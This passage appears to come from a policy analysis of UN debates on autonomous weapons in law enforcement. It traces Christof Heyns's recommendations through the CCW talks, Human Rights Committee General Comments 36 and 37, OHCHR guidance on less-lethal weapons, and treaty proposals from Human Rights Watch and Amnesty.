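Campaign groups supported both Heyns's recommendation and the CCW talks. In its statement to the Council on 13 June, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) backed efforts "in any fora" and asked states to support substantive discussions in both forums, aimed at new international law. Amnesty International wanted any future talks to deal with human rights law as well as humanitarian law.

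Three weeks later, Maya Brehm of Article 36 spoke for the Campaign. Her *Presentation to the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (Brehm, 2014) said it was crucial that the CCW not be the only forum, and that states should hear from human rights lawyers and police officers, among others. Yet the Campaign's most specific request was for a more formal process at the CCW, with four weeks of talks instead of four days. WILPF likewise hoped for a formal group of government experts and eventually a new protocol to the treaty. The campaigners had no comparably detailed plan for the Council. Focusing on the CCW was sensible if the aim was a binding ban, which the Council cannot impose.

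### The dispute over forum

The most practical argument for the CCW was that the countries building the weapons would take part. In 2013 the US wanted a forum that included states with autonomous capabilities or considering them. Israel, the maker of the Harpy, and South Korea, home of the SGR-A1 sentry gun, both first spoke publicly on the subject at the CCW meeting that November, according to Wareham's list. But the Human Rights Council could attract powerful states too, since all five permanent members of the Security Council had spoken about autonomous weapons there in May 2013.

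France was also right about expertise. In the Council's 2013 debate, each state had up to three minutes. At the CCW a year later, roboticists, lawyers and military officers presented over several days, and delegates could question them. The treaty's parties can also adopt binding rules, as they did in 1995 when they banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them widely. The disadvantage is that the parties decide by consensus, so each has a veto, including those with the most to lose from a ban.

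The UK's claim that existing law was adequate, if correct, counts against a new treaty in any forum. Belarus made a similar point at the CCW in May 2014, remarking that if existing humanitarian law settled the matter, states might as well disband the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-backed negotiating body in Geneva. The UK also said that weapons "governed by international humanitarian law" belonged in other forums. That is a reason to send wartime uses elsewhere, but not police robots, since humanitarian law does not govern ordinary policing.

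Heyns's reply relied on this difference. According to WILPF, he told its event on 11 June 2014 that human rights law could fill gaps in three areas: the dignity of people in war, including combatants; the security of people facing less-lethal weapons in law enforcement; and operations below the threshold of armed conflict, such as some counter-terrorism. His case was strongest for the last two. The CCW originally covered wars between states, and the 2001 amendment that extended it to civil wars expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances, where police would use a crowd-control robot.

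WILPF also reports that he argued that if the weapons proved incompatible with human rights, other forums would have to ban them. As a prediction, this was too optimistic, because the Council can express a view on the law but cannot make the CCW's parties agree on anything, and the UK had already rejected both the Council's role and a ban.

Heyns returned to the problem in September 2016 in his last report to the General Assembly as Special Rapporteur (A/71/372). He described armed drones and fully autonomous weapons as two generations of unmanned systems that were depersonalising the use of force, in law enforcement as well as in armed conflict. The disarmament work did not cover policing, which he called a "protection gap", and he wanted the Human Rights Council to stay engaged because the right to life was at stake.

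His opponents could answer that the CCW's parties were free to consider human rights, as Mexico and others had in 2014. Sierra Leone went further that November and suggested a hybrid forum for disarmament and human rights, according to Boulanin and Grip. This would have met much of Heyns's concern and kept the weapons experts involved. His successor as Special Rapporteur, Agnès Callamard, also seems to have seen less of a division between the two fields. Callamard (2016) said that the use of drones and autonomous weapons in conflict and in law enforcement had shown the need for new laws, and added that the CCW was considering these. But discussing human rights under a treaty does not extend the treaty to the police. States would have to agree on a wider scope or write separate rules.

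### The treaty talks up to November 2026

In November 2014 the CCW's parties agreed to hold another informal meeting in April 2015, although Russia doubted that the talks should continue. At their Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, the parties set up a formal group of governmental experts. The CCW's *Final report* (2017) shows that the group's mandate kept the word "lethal" and India's phrase about the objectives and purposes of the treaty.

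The group was still working nine years later. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, and scheduled two more sessions of the group for 2026. The Seventh Review Conference, on 16–20 November 2026, then gave the experts until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

The parties could still decide to cover policing in a new protocol, because the 2001 amendment allows later protocols to set their own scope, which could extend beyond armed conflict. Every party would have to agree, including any that thinks the treaty should cover only the law of war.

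## What became of the recommendations

While the CCW's parties negotiated, other UN bodies acted on much of what Heyns had asked for in 2014. He wanted the Human Rights Council to keep autonomous weapons on its agenda, and he wanted a new official interpretation of the right to life and independent standards for less-lethal weapons. By October 2022, about a year and a half after his death, they had met each request in some form. But the Council focused on military technology, and the clearest rule about police came from the Human Rights Committee, a separate body that Heyns had joined in 2017.

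### The Council's attention to autonomous weapons

The first follow-up was a joint report on how states should manage assemblies (A/HRC/31/66), which Heyns published in February 2016 with Maina Kiai, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of peaceful assembly and association. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quotes their recommendation that autonomous weapons systems "that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited". Heyns's position had hardened since 2013, when he asked only for a moratorium.

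The Council requested this report in resolution 25/38, according to the UN human rights office's *Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019). That resolution dates from March 2014, three months before Heyns presented his report on police force, so the request was not a response to his 2014 recommendation. The Council had asked about protests, and the two rapporteurs decided to include autonomous weapons.

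Kiai and Heyns also wrote that police using advanced technology must always remain "personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". This rule is stricter than the ban and easier to apply. The manager of the automatic tear-gas barrier may have meaningful control over it, but is clearly not in personal control when the valve opens by itself, as an operator pressing a button would be. The rule therefore permits remotely controlled weapons but excludes autonomous ones, and it covers tear gas as well as bullets. However, it is a recommendation from two independent experts and is not binding.

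The Council's own main step was resolution 51/22 of 7 October 2022. Austria and Panama led it, and the Council adopted it by consensus, according to ARTICLE 19's *Highlights from the 51st Session of the Human Rights Council*. In the draft, UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022), Austria and five Latin American states stressed "the imperative that the human element remains central in the use of force". They recognised that automated decision-making could contribute to violations of human rights and humanitarian law, and that unrepresentative data could reproduce existing discrimination. The practical request was only for a study, which the Council's Advisory Committee, a group of experts who carry out research for it, was to present three years later.

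The draft ends with the Council deciding to "remain seized of the matter", the wording Heyns had used in recommendation 145. For military uses, this was largely a belated acceptance of his request. In 2014 the United Kingdom had said that the Council was not the place to discuss any weapon system. By 2022 the UK was a member of the Council, and neither it nor any other state forced a vote. States can join a consensus without agreeing, but the Council was now examining weapons technology under human rights law.

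The draft does not mention policing or Heyns. A study of military technology could still address some of his concerns, since strikes outside recognised armed conflicts are usually carried out by armed forces. It would be much less relevant to a city police force buying a crowd-control robot.

The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee (2025) completed the study, A/HRC/60/63, that July. The study defines the military domain as the operating environment of the armed forces and defence-related activities, "including security forces". In many countries security forces guard borders and break up protests, so the definition could cover some law enforcement. But a narrower reading is just as plausible, because the definition refers to defence.

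The Advisory Committee cites Heyns's 2017 article when it argues that using algorithms to classify and target people reduces human life to data. It gives the example of software mistaking a disabled person's assistive device for a weapon, which would be as dangerous at a police cordon as at a military checkpoint.

The Advisory Committee also describes a disagreement over the Martens clause, an old provision of the law of war that appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Supporters of a ban argue that autonomous weapons could violate the clause. Others read it as a reason to regulate the weapons without banning them, and some doubt that it has much legal value. The Committee finds general agreement that humans should keep control of autonomous weapons, but no specific international rules to ensure this.

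India rejected the premise of the study when the Council discussed it on 25 September 2025. Its delegate said that humanitarian law, "not human rights law", governs these technologies in the military domain and that the CCW was the right forum (Permanent Mission of India, *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5*, 2025). This overstates the division between the two bodies of law. The right to life continues to apply in war, although humanitarian law generally determines which killings in combat count as arbitrary. India's argument has some practical force in combat, because a lawyer would often reach the same result under either body of law, but it has none for ordinary policing.

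The Council did not build on the study at that session. It adopted 35 resolutions, and the list in UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixtieth Regular Session after Adopting 35 Resolutions* (2025) includes none on military technology. A cash shortage may be part of the reason. The Council's president said it had already prevented the Council from carrying out some of the work it had ordered.

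A year later, at the session that ended in October 2026, the Council adopted its first resolution specifically about artificial intelligence and human rights. Bangladesh and other states from the Global South led it and were concerned that a few actors would hold most of the technical capacity, according to Velez's *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (2026), written for the International Commission of Jurists. In a joint assessment published in the International Service for Human Rights' *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups welcomed the resolution but found it weak on freedom of assembly and on surveillance with AI, the subjects closest to Heyns's worries about police.

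### The right to life and the right to protest

Heyns had also wanted a new general comment on the right to life from the Human Rights Committee, whose general comments explain what the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires. The Committee's 18 independent experts monitor how states comply with the Covenant. It is separate from the Human Rights Council, which consists of governments.

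The UN Human Rights Committee's earlier general comments on the right to life dated from 1982 and 1984. The second was about nuclear weapons, so the Committee had already accepted that a weapon could be a human rights issue. It replaced both with General Comment 36 in October 2018.

The Committee wrote that autonomous weapons systems "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions about the right to life. It concluded that states should not develop such weapons or put them into operation, "either in times of war or in times of peace", unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a study by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, quotes this conclusion.

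The reference to peace extends the rule to policing, which the CCW's mandate does not cover. But the rule is conditional, which makes it closer to the moratorium Heyns proposed in 2013 than to the ban he and Kiai proposed in 2016. It places the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the weapon. The quoted passage does not specify who must be satisfied or what evidence is required, so a government could run its own tests, declare that its machine complied and claim to have met the condition.

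It is hard to say how much of this passage is due to Heyns. Two other Committee members, Nigel Rodley and Yuval Shany, led the drafting, which began before he joined in 2017. Heyns was a member when the Committee adopted the text. The passage's concern with compassion and judgement resembles that of his 2013 report, but by 2018 campaigners and several governments had been making the same argument for years.

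His part in General Comment 37, on peaceful assembly, is much clearer. He led the drafting as the Committee's rapporteur, and the Committee adopted it in July 2020, eight months before he died. Under the comment, police at an assembly "must never" use weapons that can apply lethal force to people there "without meaningful human intervention once a system has been deployed".

This prohibition applies even to a machine that passes its tests. The phrase "once a system has been deployed" also rules out the argument that people exercise enough control by deciding where to put a weapon. A commander who chooses the street and the time but lets an armed robot choose its targets breaks the rule in General Comment 37.

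The prohibition also covers only lethal force at assemblies, so it does not apply to an automatic gun at a prison fence, or to the tear-gas barrier unless the gas could kill. Heyns had objected to the word "lethal" in August 2014, but it appeared in the comment he drafted six years later, probably because 18 experts could agree more easily on a rule about killing. Automatic tear gas must still meet the general requirements of necessity and proportionality, but anyone objecting to it would have to argue from those requirements.

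Both comments carry more weight than a Special Rapporteur's report, although they are not treaties and states sometimes dispute the Committee's interpretations. The Committee relies on the comments when it examines governments' records and when it decides individuals' complaints against countries that accept that procedure. The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it gives the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant "great weight". The Covenant binds only the states that have joined it, and China has signed but never ratified it.

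Of the three texts, the more authoritative ones are narrower or more conditional. The 2016 report, which has the least legal standing, would require an officer to keep personal control of all force that police deliver through advanced technology.

### Standards for less-lethal weapons

In August 2014, Heyns requested expert work on less-lethal weapons and unmanned systems. The High Commissioner's office (OHCHR) eventually met the request on less-lethal weapons, but not on unmanned systems. OHCHR traces its guidance on less-lethal weapons to paragraph 67(i) of the 2016 joint report, in which Heyns and Kiai repeated the request for an expert group.

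The group grew out of an academic partnership already forming. More than 50 specialists in policing, human rights, weapons law and criminal justice took part in four meetings in Geneva and Cambridge in 2017 and 2018. OHCHR also invited written comments and held a consultation for states. It launched the guidance in October 2019, during a session of the Human Rights Committee, and published it in 2020. The main contributors listed include the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights, which Heyns had directed, and an unnamed member of the Human Rights Committee, very probably Heyns.

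The link between request and result is better documented for this recommendation than for any of the others, but the request had changed by 2016. According to OHCHR's summary, the 2016 version concerned how human rights law applies to less-lethal weapons, particularly at assemblies. The summary doesn't mention unmanned systems. This omission matters because experts can set a safe dose for both a pepper-spray canister and a drone that sprays pepper, but only the drone raises the question of who decides to release it.

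### What police have done with armed machines

Police have mostly armed machines that a person controls from a distance. The best-known case came in July 2016, a few months after Heyns and Kiai published their report. A gunman in Dallas had killed five police officers and was holding out in a college building. After negotiations failed, police killed him with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. Officers chose the target and set off the charge, so the operation satisfied the requirement of personal control. It is unclear whether it satisfied the requirement of necessity, because using the robot removed the danger to officers that might otherwise have justified shooting him at once.

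In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let the city's police use robots to kill in extreme situations. It reversed the decision a week later, after protests, even though the robots would have been under human control.

A case from the same month comes closer to autonomy. The Associated Press reported that the Israeli army had mounted remotely controlled turrets above the Al-Aroub refugee camp in the occupied West Bank. The turrets could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and they used artificial intelligence to track targets. Soldiers operated them, so they were not autonomous weapons under Heyns's definition, but the software did part of the aiming. The army was also using them on residents and protesters, a mix of military and police work that neither the CCW nor a study of the "military domain" handles well.

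Software that could take over more of the decision to use force is already on the market. Human Rights Watch describes video systems whose makers claim they can recognise weapons, and reports widespread use of surveillance drones to record and profile protesters, including in France, Hong Kong and the Occupied Palestinian Territory. None of these systems applies force, but an engineer could connect them to something that does, and the connection would probably be easier to build than the parts themselves. This is a better reason for concern than the list of products Heyns had in 2014.

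The Human Rights Watch report does not establish that police are using fully autonomous weapons. It refers to their "expected use" in law enforcement, and its chapter on peaceful assembly gives surveillance drones as existing examples but no case of a machine selecting and firing on a protester.

### What Amnesty and Human Rights Watch want

Amnesty International (2024) made a submission to the UN Secretary-General on autonomous weapons in law enforcement, after the General Assembly requested views on these weapons in resolution 78/241. Amnesty observed that much of the debate had been about military use and humanitarian law. It argued that police use raises "intractable challenges" under human rights law and the standards on the use of force. Heyns had made a similar argument to the Council ten years earlier.

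Human Rights Watch develops the argument in more detail. It helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and openly wants a treaty, so its study argues for one side, but some of its points are new and persuasive. For example, people may behave differently in front of a machine. Someone who doesn't know how to surrender to a robot may freeze, panic or run, and the robot may classify the fear as a threat. The machine would then have helped cause the behaviour that triggered its use of force. Better image recognition would not necessarily solve this, since the software might identify the person's movements correctly and still attribute them to the wrong cause.

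Protests add further difficulties. Demonstrators carry mock weapons as props and wear gas masks or hoods, and some pushing and shoving does not make an assembly violent. Peaceful marchers may also be defending themselves from counter-protesters. An officer at the scene can misjudge all of this too, but can ask a steward what is happening. Human Rights Watch adds that armed machines might deter people from protesting even without firing. It quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the threat of automated violence could help tyrants stay in power, much as fear of the police and army already does.

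The study is less convincing when it predicts the limits of future machines. It says an autonomous weapon is unlikely ever to interpret people in context as well as a human does, or to be able to talk down an armed suspect. Software can already hold a long conversation and describe what is happening in a video. It is uncertain whether a frightened man with a gun would listen to it, but a legal rule that depends on software failing at these tasks could be out of date within a few years. The study seems to allow for this, since it argues that the objection from dignity would remain even if the technical problems were solved.

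They want a treaty on autonomous weapons that applies in both war and policing. They say at least 129 countries support the general aim of a binding instrument to prohibit and regulate these weapons. The treaty would place a general duty on states to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. It would ban autonomous weapons that operate without such control, and any that target people. It would regulate the rest through rules on matters such as where and for how long a weapon may operate, and whether its operator understands it and can intervene.

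The ban on targeting people would make the largest difference to police. It would prohibit the tear-gas barrier however much control the manager had, because the barrier detects a person and applies force to them. It would also prohibit an autonomous machine that could reliably save a hostage when no human could react in time. Human Rights Watch in effect accepts that drawback in exchange for a rule that police forces would find hard to evade.

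It also calls for negotiations in a forum that decides by vote, which rules out the CCW as it now works. The General Assembly is the obvious alternative. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons for the fourth year running, with 163 states in favour, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. States negotiating there could include police weapons from the start without every government's consent, but the states most interested in building the weapons could refuse to join the treaty.
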